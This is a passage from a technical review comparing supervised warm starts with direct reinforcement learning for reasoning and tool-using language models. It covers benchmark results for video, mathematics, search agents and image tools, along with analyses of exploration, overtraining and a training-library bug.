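| Direct RL | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 | 48.79 | 55.10 |
| SFT, then RL | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 | 50.84 | 55.66 |

The most obvious difference is that SFT alone raised both averages in visual mathematics but lowered all three video scores. RL then recovered little of what the video model had lost.

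Part of the explanation is that many video questions depend on seeing the right thing, rather than on working through several steps as mathematics problems do. Liu and colleagues retested three existing video reasoning models and found that they did slightly better on VideoMME when they answered at once than when they reasoned first. Reasoning helped all three only on VideoMMMU, which includes lectures with mathematics and physics. Demonstrations of long reasoning could therefore do little to help on most video questions.

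But the tasks can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning before answering lowered the three models' VideoMME scores by at most 2.1 points, while SFT lowered the score by 5.9. SFT also lowered the score on VideoMMMU, where reasoning should have helped. Liu and colleagues blame the low quality of the demonstrations, which they took from an earlier project, Video-R1. In the visual mathematics study, by contrast, the researchers sampled solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family and kept only those with correct answers.

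Those researchers also tried other kinds of demonstrations on the 3-billion-parameter model, and not all of them helped. After a warm start on solutions with wrong answers, the final average was 48.26, slightly below direct RL's 48.79. This differs from the puzzle experiments, where wrong answers did little harm. Demonstrations that merely contain the language of self-correction are evidently not enough to teach the habit. Those that joined a wrong solution to a correct one with a sentence about reconsidering the problem gave 48.72, also no better than direct RL. In another test, 10,000 correct solutions that contained phrases such as "re-check" led to worse results than 10,000 chosen at random.

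A warm start also helped the larger model only slightly, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's average by 0.56 points, compared with 2.05 for the 3-billion-parameter model. That 0.56 came entirely from one test, We-Math. On the other three tests, two small losses outweighed one small gain. The warm-started models also had more training overall, because they received SFT in addition to the same RL. With only two model sizes, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that demonstrations help less as the model gets closer to its demonstrator.

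Demonstrations don't have to match the task to be useful. A separate paper with a similar title, *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), compared warm starts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on two text-only mathematics sets and two sets with images. Training on the text-only sets substantially improved performance on both text problems and problems with images. The researchers conclude that existing demonstrations with images may be too simple to teach advanced reasoning, and they used only text for their own warm start.

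A developer can catch some bad warm starts by testing the model after SFT and before RL. The video model's scores had already fallen by then. Across seven warm starts in the visual mathematics study, the average score after SFT correlated with the average score after RL at about 0.82. But a higher score after SFT doesn't guarantee a better final model. SFT on short solutions improved Mistral-Small-24B, yet after RL it still scored lower than the version trained without SFT.

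## Whether a warm start widens or narrows exploration

SFT on demonstrations can give RL more correct solutions to reinforce, as it did for the cell-puzzle model. It can also leave RL with fewer kinds of solutions to try, as it seems to have done for Mistral-Small-24B, and a single SFT run can have both effects.

This is because the loss is lowest when the model gives equal probability to each different solution in the training data for a problem, so a single solution gets probability 1 and each of 23 solutions gets 1/23. Either way, the model may learn solutions it would almost never have written, but other solutions become less likely because probabilities add up to 1. A short warm start stops well before the loss reaches its minimum, and each further pass over the same examples brings the model closer to reproducing them exactly.

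### Telling widening from sharpening

Suppose a model is tested on two problems, A and B, and RL or SFT changes its success rates in one of two ways.

| Model | Success on A | Success on B | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 81% |
| Sharpened | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Widened | 10% | 10% | 10% | 97% |

Widening raises pass@32, while sharpening raises pass@1 but leaves pass@32 flat or lowers it. The sharpened model is far more useful to someone who asks each question once, but it can't learn anything about B from further RL, because every attempt in every group on B fails.

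Pass@32 counts solved problems, though, and a model could solve all of them with a single method. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, counted solutions instead. They sampled 256 responses per problem from four related models, grouped responses with similar text, and counted the groups. These are the averages per problem on AIME 2024 for models of 1.5 billion parameters:

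| Model | Distinct correct solutions | Distinct incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| Direct RL | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| SFT | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 |

SFT increased the number of correct solutions fivefold, and RL mostly removed incorrect ones. RL after SFT did not reduce the number of correct solutions here, but on AIME 2025 it reduced it from 14.4 to 7.0, which was still more than the base model's 4.4.

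These counts favor SFT for reasons unrelated to exploration. A model that is right more often has more correct responses to group, so it tends to have more groups. Text similarity reflects wording as well as method. The SFT model was also one of DeepSeek's distilled models, trained on a very large set of demonstrations from a much stronger model, so the result shows SFT at its best.

### A model trained from scratch

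Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, ran a more controlled comparison. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained each checkpoint in three ways, with direct RL, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, and continued every run until it stopped improving.

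The training problems came from OpenMathInstruct, which has an average of 23 worked solutions per problem. Ordinary SFT used one solution per problem, chosen at random, while a second version, "SFT-Gold", used them all. RL used only the final answers, with a small reward for format, and sampled 32 rollouts per problem.

On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, direct RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After four billion tokens, about a fifth of what is usually considered efficient for a model of this size, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. From ten billion tokens on, direct RL beat SFT alone and matched SFT followed by RL, even though SFT gave the model a worked solution to every problem.

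RL failed with some random seeds between four and ten billion tokens of pretraining, so the early result depended on the seed. Bansal and colleagues report the gains from seeds that worked. They also show one good and one bad seed at four billion tokens. The training rewards were nearly identical and so did not reveal the failure, but on held-out problems the bad run's reward stalled at 10%, all of it from the format reward. Its pass@1 on GSM8K barely rose, and its pass@32 fell. The problem had gone by ten billion tokens.

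Direct RL raised pass@32 along with pass@1, so exploration widened. In the warm-started run, SFT raised pass@32 substantially, and RL then lowered it slightly while still raising pass@1. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT, not RL itself, constrains exploration. They suggest that a model mostly refines solutions during RL if it has already seen them for the training problems, and otherwise has to find its own.

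The results don't support a conclusion that strong. From ten billion tokens on, direct RL, SFT alone and SFT followed by RL all had about the same pass@32, so the warm-started model didn't end up narrower than the direct one. It gained its breadth during SFT and lost a little during RL, while the direct model gained all of its breadth during RL. If SFT had used up the room for exploration, the warm-started model should have finished with a lower pass@32.

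The SFT-Gold runs are also evidence against blaming SFT in general. With all 23 solutions per problem, SFT alone had a higher pass@32 than direct RL, and adding RL gave the best pass@1 of any recipe. This is expected from the loss, since the model no longer has a single solution to converge on. Bansal and colleagues consider it unrealistic to get so many good solutions in most fields, because people or frontier models would have to write them.

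SFT did lower average scores on six general tests outside mathematics by four to eight points, whether the model trained on one solution per problem or all of them. Direct RL left these scores essentially unchanged.

### Harder problems and better pretraining

Direct RL was less successful on MATH, a set of competition problems. It improved the model but never matched SFT followed by RL, even when it started from the last checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap.

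They pretrained a model four times as large on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the small model, and the gap remained. They then added ten billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data for a one-billion-parameter model. Direct RL now improved the model much more and matched SFT alone, and the gap to SFT followed by RL narrowed.

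This is good evidence for the pretraining view, because the small model with better data gained more from RL than the large model without it. It is weaker evidence that a model can do without demonstrations, because the developers had moved part of the warm start into pretraining. More than a billion of the extra tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems, some written as conversations and some as programs.

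The researchers also tested whether more rollouts would help when successes are rare. They trained the existing OLMo2 1B model on 10,000 easy and 10,000 hard problems, using either five or 64 rollouts per problem. A problem counted as hard if the model solved it in at most eight of 64 attempts. On each set, training with five rollouts and with 64 led to similar final accuracy. Training with 64 rollouts took fewer problems to reach that accuracy, but training with five took less computation, especially on the hard set.

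Spreading the same number of rollouts over more problems gives more groups to learn from. If the success rate is 1/16, a group of 64 rollouts contains a success about 98% of the time and a group of five only about 28% of the time. But 64 rollouts are enough for nearly 13 groups of five, and on average 3.5 of those contain a success. Spreading the rollouts wouldn't help with a problem that the model never solves.

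The base model's pass@k predicted its performance after RL fairly well, which fits the success-rate view. But all of these results come from small models on two mathematics tests, and the pretraining data had a much higher share of mathematics than ordinary web text.

### Whether RL adds ability

Bansal and colleagues were responding to a dispute that began when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, but doesn't teach it new ones. If Yue and colleagues are right, a warm start matters a great deal, because only demonstrations or something like them can extend what the model can solve.

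One study compared models with their RL-trained versions on the same problems, allowing up to hundreds of attempts at each. The RL-trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one of the study's own training runs, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

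A model given hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. For 24 of the base model's 25 such problems, at least one response had valid reasoning. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the RL-trained model's responses, so it could already produce similar responses.

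By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on demonstrations of R1's reasoning solved far more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This suggests that SFT on a stronger model's solutions widens the range of problems a model can solve, while RL narrows it.

The mathematics runs in this study were direct RL on true base models, many of them from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. So sharpening can't be only an after-effect of SFT, which is what Bansal and colleagues suggest. The two results may still be compatible. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to see the base model overtake the RL-trained one. The Qwen models that supplied most of the evidence had also probably seen many worked solutions in pretraining, in which case direct RL on them resembles RL after SFT. Mistral-Small-24B, whose pass@128 rose under direct RL, fits that explanation. Llama-3.1-8B fits it less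 well, because its base version overtook the RL-trained one despite having had much less mathematical preparation than Qwen.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but dispute what the fall means. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, the estimated pass@256 for that problem is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Even a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a pass@256 of about 92%. Training on such problems can hardly raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often, so the model can lose the ability to solve other problems.

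One test of this used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and made 20 passes over the MATH training set. By the end, the model solved 64.3% of the training problems at least seven times in eight, up from 16.0%. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed on a larger number that the base model had solved.

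When the researchers updated the model only on problems it failed in all eight rollouts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, because all eight answers would get the same reward. In this study a wrong answer scored −1 instead of 0, so training could presumably still make the sampled mistakes less likely and leave more probability for other answers. RL can therefore widen a model's exploration without demonstrations, if training concentrates on problems the model hasn't solved.

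This rebuts the claim that RL can never extend a model's abilities, but not the practical point that ordinary RL often narrows them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that ordinary RL mainly reweights what the model already samples, while distillation and search can add to it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a study of arithmetic, likewise found that RL changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of reasoning errors. Demonstrations and RL can also work together, as in Cai and colleagues' curriculum.

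### When SFT goes on too long

Even good demonstrations can narrow a model if it trains on them too many times. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming, on 5,000 problems with worked reasoning. They saved versions of the model after one to 5.8 epochs (passes over the data) and gave each the same 400 steps of RL. The figures below are averages over three seeds. The last two columns come from a separate test that used 128 samples per problem, compared with 20 in the tests during RL.

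| SFT epochs | pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | pass@10 before RL, retest | pass@10 after RL, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

The version with the best pass@1 before RL had the lowest peak during RL for every seed. Many developers pick the highest-scoring checkpoint, which here would have been the worst one for RL.

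Aphale and Liu blame low entropy. Average entropy at the start of a response fell from 0.227 after one epoch to 0.120 after 5.8 epochs. They argue that this made rollouts too similar, so more groups received identical rewards and learning stopped. In the run they describe in detail, pass@1 for the 5.8-epoch version fell to 0.085 by step 50 and 0.020 by step 200. At a success rate of 0.020, every rollout fails in about 85% of groups of eight.

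This explains the model's failure to recover better than it explains the decline. At the starting success rate of 0.187, only about 19% of groups would fail entirely, so most should still have provided a learning signal. Groups without a signal also leave the model roughly unchanged. Something else must have pushed the success rate down, and an unstable RL setup is one candidate. A penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the peak for both the one-epoch and the 5.8-epoch version, but it was tested at only one strength and with one seed.

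Another experiment raised entropy directly with label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on every possible token. Pass@1 before RL rose to 0.600, the highest in the study, but peak pass@10 during RL was only 0.214. High entropy is useful when it reflects several plausible solutions, but label smoothing also spreads probability over tokens that make no sense.

The same procedure did not harm DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in this way. Its pass@1 before RL was between 0.351 and 0.413, its peak pass@10 stayed between 0.861 and 0.891 at every length of SFT, and all versions improved slightly under RL. A stronger model may succeed often enough to tolerate overtraining, although two models are too few to establish where the limit lies.

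The size of the effect on Qwen is also doubtful. All the tests used the same 40 programming problems. In the retest, the gap between one and 5.8 epochs shrank from 0.325 to 0.044, and 1.9 epochs was best. RL also lowered the pass@10 of every Qwen version, including the one with the least SFT. Every version had at least one epoch of SFT, so the experiment shows that too much SFT can hurt, but not whether the model would have done better with none. *SimpleRL-Zoo* included a run without SFT, which performed best, but the paper's demonstrations were short.

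### Predicting the result of RL

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem on a much larger scale. They trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU hours, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model's score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in its score after RL.

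They found two common cases in which a high SFT score was a poor guide to performance after RL. Repeating the same demonstrations for up to eight epochs gave a higher score than two epochs before RL, but a visibly lower one afterwards. Training only on the shortest demonstrations also raised the score quickly, but left the model with less to gain from RL. Some repetition did help. With the same SFT budget, two passes over half of the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

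Pass@64 and the loss on demonstrations held out of training, which rises when a model starts to memorize, both predicted the outcome better. The table shows how well each measurement ranked the models by their final scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The first two rows compare models trained with different amounts of SFT. The last two compare models trained on different demonstrations, whose held-out losses aren't comparable.

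| Models compared | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, amount of SFT | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, amount of SFT | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B, choice of demonstrations | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, choice of demonstrations | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 is a sensible predictor if RL mainly turns occasional successes into reliable ones, but it isn't safe to rely on alone. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, pass@64 before RL ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932 across the five Qwen versions, so it would have been little help in predicting the differences that followed. A developer could check pass@64, held-out loss and entropy together, since all three take little compute compared with a failed RL run.

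Both the Llama and the Mistral model had already been instruction-trained. The study's only true base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, behaved differently. More demonstrations substantially raised its score before RL but made no difference to its score after RL, and repeating them made the final score worse. Kang and colleagues report that RL after SFT was in some cases substantially worse than RL on the base model. The pretraining view predicts this for a base model already trained on plenty of worked reasoning, since the warm start has little left to add and can still do harm.

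*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* offers another explanation. A demonstration may contain correct steps that the model would be unlikely to take when solving problems by itself. Ordinary SFT weights these steps the same as the rest, so some of what the model learns may be of little use once RL begins.

### Mixing demonstrations into RL

If SFT supplies new solutions and RL trains the model on its own, a developer might do better by using both at once. Bansal and colleagues tried this with a method they call parallel averaging. At each step, they compute an RL update and an SFT update with separate optimizers, then apply the average.

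This recipe gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint among recipes with one demonstration per problem. It also preserved the model's general abilities, while the recipes with a separate SFT stage lost five to eight points. However, its pass@1 was lower than that of either direct RL or SFT. That makes it a poor choice for a product that answers once, but it could be a good one for a model that will go through more RL.

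*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li et al., 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that adds a demonstration to each GRPO group. For each problem, the group contains seven of the model's own rollouts and one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. If all seven rollouts fail, the mean reward is 1/8. LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the demonstration gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The model can therefore learn from the demonstration on problems where its own rollouts alone would give no training signal. If all seven rollouts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't learn to imitate the demonstration.

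Simply adding the demonstration made entropy collapse faster than in ordinary RL. The importance weight causes this by making the update for a token roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that token. A token with p = 0.5 gets a factor of 0.25 and a token with p = 0.01 gets about 0.01, so the model mostly reinforces the parts of the demonstration it was already likely to write. Yan and colleagues correct this by multiplying the update by 0.1/(p + 0.1)². The two factors become about 0.07 and 0.08, so the less likely token now counts slightly more.

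They reported an average gain of 6.4 points over earlier RL methods on six mathematics tests. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on problems where ordinary RL had failed. Several other teams reported that similar "mixed-policy" methods beat the usual SFT followed by RL.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) showed in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that many of those comparisons used a faulty SFT baseline. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, discarded all but the first micro-batch when the optimizer ran on the CPU. With eight micro-batches, seven eighths of the demonstrations in each batch would have had no effect.

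A second bug averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If one mini-batch has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of an SFT-only model from 48.3 to 54.0, with most of the gain coming from the first fix.

The team then compared the corrected sequence with the mixed-policy methods, using the same demonstrations and two true base models. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and five for Llama-3.1-8B.

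| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL, corrected | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 as published, 46.3 when rerun | 14.4 |
| Best mixed-policy method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

Corrected SFT alone beat LUFFY on both models. With 50 steps of RL instead of 500, the corrected sequence still scored 55.6 on Qwen and used about half as much computation as LUFFY. On three tests outside mathematics, however, the full sequence averaged 59.9, while a method called SRFT averaged 62.5.

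The much larger gap on Llama supports the success-rate view. After SFT, Llama began RL with a training reward of about 60%. With LUFFY, it began near zero and was still below 30% after 500 steps. One demonstration among eight rollouts provides a signal, but it appears to be a slow way to teach a model a subject it barely knows. Some of the published Llama scores came from runs with a simpler prompt, so some comparisons in that column are inexact, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

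Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, separate a model's final performance into the level it reaches after SFT and the most RL can add. They too found that SFT followed by RL beats mixing the two, with large-scale SFT as the foundation.

The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024 and affected several popular training frameworks, so other studies that found little benefit from a warm start, including those outside mixed-policy research, may have tested a badly trained one. Limozin and colleagues leave open whether mixing would still help after a proper SFT stage, since none of the methods they tested was designed to follow one.

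The results from Limozin and colleagues don't settle whether parallel averaging helps, either. Bansal and colleagues found its advantage in pass@32, and they trained with verl, a library that doesn't have the DeepSpeed bug. Limozin and colleagues compared only average accuracy, on which parallel averaging was already behind.

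## Tool use with and without a warm start

In most of the experiments so far, the model wrote every token of its rollouts, but a model with tools writes only part of each rollout. It writes a request, such as a search query or a few lines of Python. A program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing. One rollout can contain dozens of these turns.

Some teams call a warm start indispensable for teaching tool use with RL, while others report that RL without one works as well or better. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between their tasks.

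### One search, several ways to fail

A question might describe a bridge without naming it and ask when its designer's old school closed. The model has to identify the bridge, then the designer, then the school, before it can look up the date. Li and colleagues treat Search-R1, a direct RL system, as the standard recipe for such tasks. Its prompt tells the model to reason inside one pair of tags, write each query inside a second pair and give the answer inside a third.

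The first query can fail on syntax alone. If the model leaves out the closing tag, the program finds no query and returns nothing. The model can also skip the search and guess a year from memory, which is quick and occasionally right.

If the query works, the rollout then includes several passages of web text. The standard recipe leaves their tokens out of the update because the model didn't write them, and RL would otherwise train it to write web pages. But the passages still affect what the model writes next. *ASTER* (Zhang et al.) cites earlier findings that tool output pushes a model towards tokens to which it assigns low probability, and that this drift builds up over several turns and can make the gradients explode. The mismatch between the training and inference engines affects uncertain tokens most, so the text just after a search result is a likely place for an unstable run to go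 wrong.

If the passages describe the wrong bridge, the model needs a different query, but it may repeat the old one or stop searching and answer anyway. If it keeps searching, the results take up context, which may run out before the model reaches an answer.

The reward usually depends only on the final answer. Suppose a question requires the model to find a bridge, then its designer, then the designer's school. If the model finds the right bridge and designer but the wrong school, the rollout gets no reward. When another rollout in the group succeeds, the update makes all three searches in the failed rollout less probable, including the two good ones.

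### Why a model gives up a useful tool

A model can often solve math problems without a tool. Suppose it solves 70% of problems by reasoning in text. With a Python interpreter, it solves 85% when it uses the tool well and 30% when it uses it badly, for example by failing to recover from an error message. If it uses the tool well half the time, its success rate with the tool is 57.5%. Rollouts without the tool get more reward on average, so RL makes them more common, even though using the tool well would solve the most problems.

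This model would have to use the tool well about 73% of the time to match its success rate without it. If it could solve only 40% of the problems in text, 18% would be enough. So the better a model reasons without a tool, the more often it must use the tool well before RL will reinforce tool use. A warm start that raised the share of good use from 50% to 80% would bring the success rate with the tool to 74%, and RL would then favor the tool.

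### Many calls or few

The *ASTER* experiments began with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which was already good at reasoning in text. Its only tool was a Python interpreter, which it could call up to 50 times per problem. Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of starting RL.

| Start | Calls in most demonstrations | Tool use during RL |
|---|---|---|
| No warm start | – | Fell to a minimum |
| No warm start, reward only for correct answers with a tool call | – | Rose, then often fell back to shallow checks |
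| Demonstrations from ReTool | 1–2 | Rose, then fell |
| Demonstrations from DemyAgent | 1–2 | Settled at about 4 calls |
| ASTER's 45,000 demonstrations | More varied, with many more long examples | Stayed high |

They call it "interaction collapse" when the model reverts to plain text, with at most a trivial check at the end. Requiring a tool call didn't prevent it, because one call was enough to earn the reward.

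The last run was the most accurate. The two warm starts with short demonstrations did no better than direct RL, so demonstrations of tool use were not enough. ReTool made its demonstrations by replacing calculations in written solutions with code. This leaves the original reasoning largely intact, so a model that imitates these demonstrations learns to use Python as a calculator.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the models' planning, coding, error handling and tool use. All three warm-started models got higher grades than the model trained by direct RL, although two of them were no more accurate than it was. The grading scheme gives its lowest tool-efficiency marks to long reasoning by hand, so it would penalize a model that solves problems well without tools.

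They next divided their own demonstrations by number of calls and repeated the experiment with each subset. The ranking by final accuracy on AIME 2025 was:

1. at least nine calls (4,000 examples)
2. the full set (45,000 examples)
3. at most five calls (37,000 examples)
4. at most one call (22,000 examples)

The model that started from the 4,000 long examples also kept the highest entropy throughout RL. In each run, the number of tool calls stayed close to the pattern in the demonstrations.

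The smallest set did best, but its long examples may not be the only reason. Zhang and colleagues' usual SFT makes six passes over the data with 128 examples per step, so 4,000 examples would take about 190 steps and 45,000 would take about 2,100. Too much SFT can lower entropy by itself. The number of steps can't explain the whole ranking, though, because the set with at most one call needed fewer steps than the set with at most five and still did worse. Problems that take nine calls are probably also harder, which may have made them better training material.

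The final recipe used the 4,000 long examples, followed by RL with a limit of 18,000 tokens and then 32,000. The table shows accuracy at each stage. The original models' scores are for reasoning in text alone.

| Test and model size | Original model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 4B | 72.7 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| HMMT 2025, 4B | 48.1 | 43.3 | 73.3 |
| BeyondAIME, 4B | 43.6 | 27.4 | 53.9 |
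| AIME 2025, 1.7B | 38.3 | 19.0 | 59.6 |

The 4-billion-parameter model lost 18 points on AIME 2025 after SFT, which might have led a developer to abandon the warm start. In the video experiments, a similar drop did predict a worse final model. The difference may be that ASTER's SFT replaced one way of solving problems with another that the model hadn't yet mastered. A developer working on tool use should therefore check whether the model keeps making sensible tool calls, as well as its score.

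A drop in tool calls isn't always a bad sign. In the first stage of ASTER's RL, calls per problem fell and then levelled off while accuracy recovered. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model cutting redundant calls. The number rose again when they raised the token limit.

Training a model to use a tool heavily can also make it perform worse when few calls are available. Another test began with a warm start on the 4,000 long examples, then capped the number of calls during RL at either ten or 50. When the finished models could make up to 256 calls, the one trained with the higher cap scored 83.0% and the other 77.7%. With only two calls, the higher-cap model scored 32.3% and the other 51.5%. Both scores are well below the 72.7% that the original model achieved without the tool, so the training had made the model depend on it.

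### Long searches on the web

A model can work on a math problem without its tool, but it usually can't answer a question about an obscure fact that way. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, a post-trained model, to answer questions by searching and reading web pages. They built the questions from Wikipedia and replaced names, dates and numbers with vague descriptions. OpenAI's o3 needed about 20 tool calls on average to answer one, and the researchers used 14,000 of its successful attempts as the demonstrations.

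They then compared RL with and without the warm start on three sets of search questions. BrowseComp is very hard, BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese counterpart, and Xbench-DS is a somewhat easier Chinese set. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Untrained | Direct RL | SFT, then RL | Calls, direct RL | Calls, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 33.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 10.4 | 15.8 | 18.7 | 8.2 | 20.4 |
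| Xbench-DS | 20.0 | 33.3 | 35.3 | 6.8 | 16.5 |

Without the warm start, the model learned to search more often during RL, but it repeated more of its queries. The warm-started model learned to vary its queries, and the share it repeated fell during training. So direct RL increased the number of searches without improving them much. Unlike interaction collapse, this problem wouldn't show up in a count of tool calls.

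The warm start helped most on the test where the untrained model scored lowest. On BrowseComp it more than tripled the score of direct RL, while on Xbench-DS it added only two points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of agent needs plenty of good SFT, but direct RL alone raised the Xbench-DS score by 13 points.

The comparison may also favor the warm start. RL used 5,700 questions that the warm-started model had answered correctly in some but not all of four attempts. If the direct run used the same questions, many were probably too hard for the untrained model, and most of its groups would have contained no correct answer. Choosing questions to suit the untrained model would have made the test fairer.

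The quality of the search tool used in training also mattered. A warm-started model trained with a simple Wikipedia search and tested with the paper's own search tool scored 6.7% on BrowseComp instead of 10.0%. If searching longer with a poor tool seldom finds anything new, RL would do little to reinforce it.

As in *ASTER*, long demonstrations worked better. After SFT alone, a model trained on examples with at least ten calls scored 7.1% on BrowseComp, while one trained on shorter examples scored 2.8%. But the first model ran out of context on 80% of the questions, compared with 5% for the second. *InfoAgent* therefore recommends adding a few short examples, whereas *ASTER* did best with long ones only. The difference may be because search results take up far more context than the output of a short program.

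Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tool-Star*, designed their demonstrations on nearly the opposite principle. They removed examples that made too many tool calls or repeated a call, and they standardized the format. The demonstrations showed a solution without tools if the model could already solve the problem in text, and showed tool use if only the tool led to the right answer. They used the hardest problems for RL. This is a sensible way to teach a model when a tool is worth using, but *ASTER* suggests that a cap on calls could also remove the most useful examples.

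WebSailor, another system for hard web searches, is stronger evidence for a warm start because it began with a base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Li and colleagues compared direct RL with RL after a small warm start on filtered samples, and the warm-started model reached much higher final performance. They attribute the difference to extremely sparse rewards early in training and slow learning over many turns. This explanation fits the success-rate view, since every extra search step that has to go right lowers the chance of any reward.

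ARPO, which trains models to use several tools, also includes a warm start. Li and colleagues report that its developers added it to keep the reward from collapsing early in RL. That was a design decision, so it is weaker evidence than WebSailor's comparison. But ARPO's method supports the concern about outside text. It samples extra continuations where the model's entropy jumps after a tool result, because the model is least sure how to continue there.

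A user's reply, like a tool's output, is text that the model didn't write. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models in conversations with simulated users, for example to plan a trip around preferences that the user reveals only when asked. They report that a warm start kept RL from levelling off early, and that performance more than doubled in some environments. They also found that using the reward for each turn unchanged often made the signal too sparse and quickly led to collapse. To avoid this, they tried other schemes, such as crediting early turns for later progress. So when sparse rewards are the problem, changing the reward is an alternative or a useful addition to demonstrations.

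### Tools that edit images

In preliminary runs with direct RL for *ImagineAgent*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw a model call its tools less and less often on a much shorter task. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is given a picture and lists which people are doing what to which objects. It can crop the picture, look up the meaning of an action, or have an image generator extend the scene or show it from another angle. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the edited images looked too different from those in the model's earlier training.

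They then fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 worked examples before RL. The scores below are mean average precision, which is higher when the model finds more of the true interactions and reports fewer false ones.

| Training | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.47 |
| Direct RL | 1,000 | 24.54 |
| SFT only | 750 | 27.23 |
| SFT, then RL | 1,750 | 36.76 |

The full sequence had 75% more training steps than direct RL, so the 12-point gap between them exaggerates the value of the warm start. The gain from the RL stage is a fairer comparison because that stage lasted 1,000 steps in both cases. RL added 9.5 points after the warm start and 6.1 without it, so the demonstrations made RL more effective.

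It is less clear that the demonstrations helped by preserving tool use. Removing any one of the five tools lowered the final score by at most two points. This may be because the tools can partly replace one another, but the demonstrations also taught the model to list every person and object and consider each possible pair. That could have helped even if the model had never called a tool.

### Where direct RL was enough

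Search-R1 and ZeroSearch both skipped the warm start and needed only a reward for the correct final answer. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, MEM1 also needed only that reward, while R1-Searcher and ASearcher added just a format reward. All five include runs that started from true base models, mostly with about seven billion parameters. A base model can therefore learn to call a search engine through RL alone if the prompt explains the tags.

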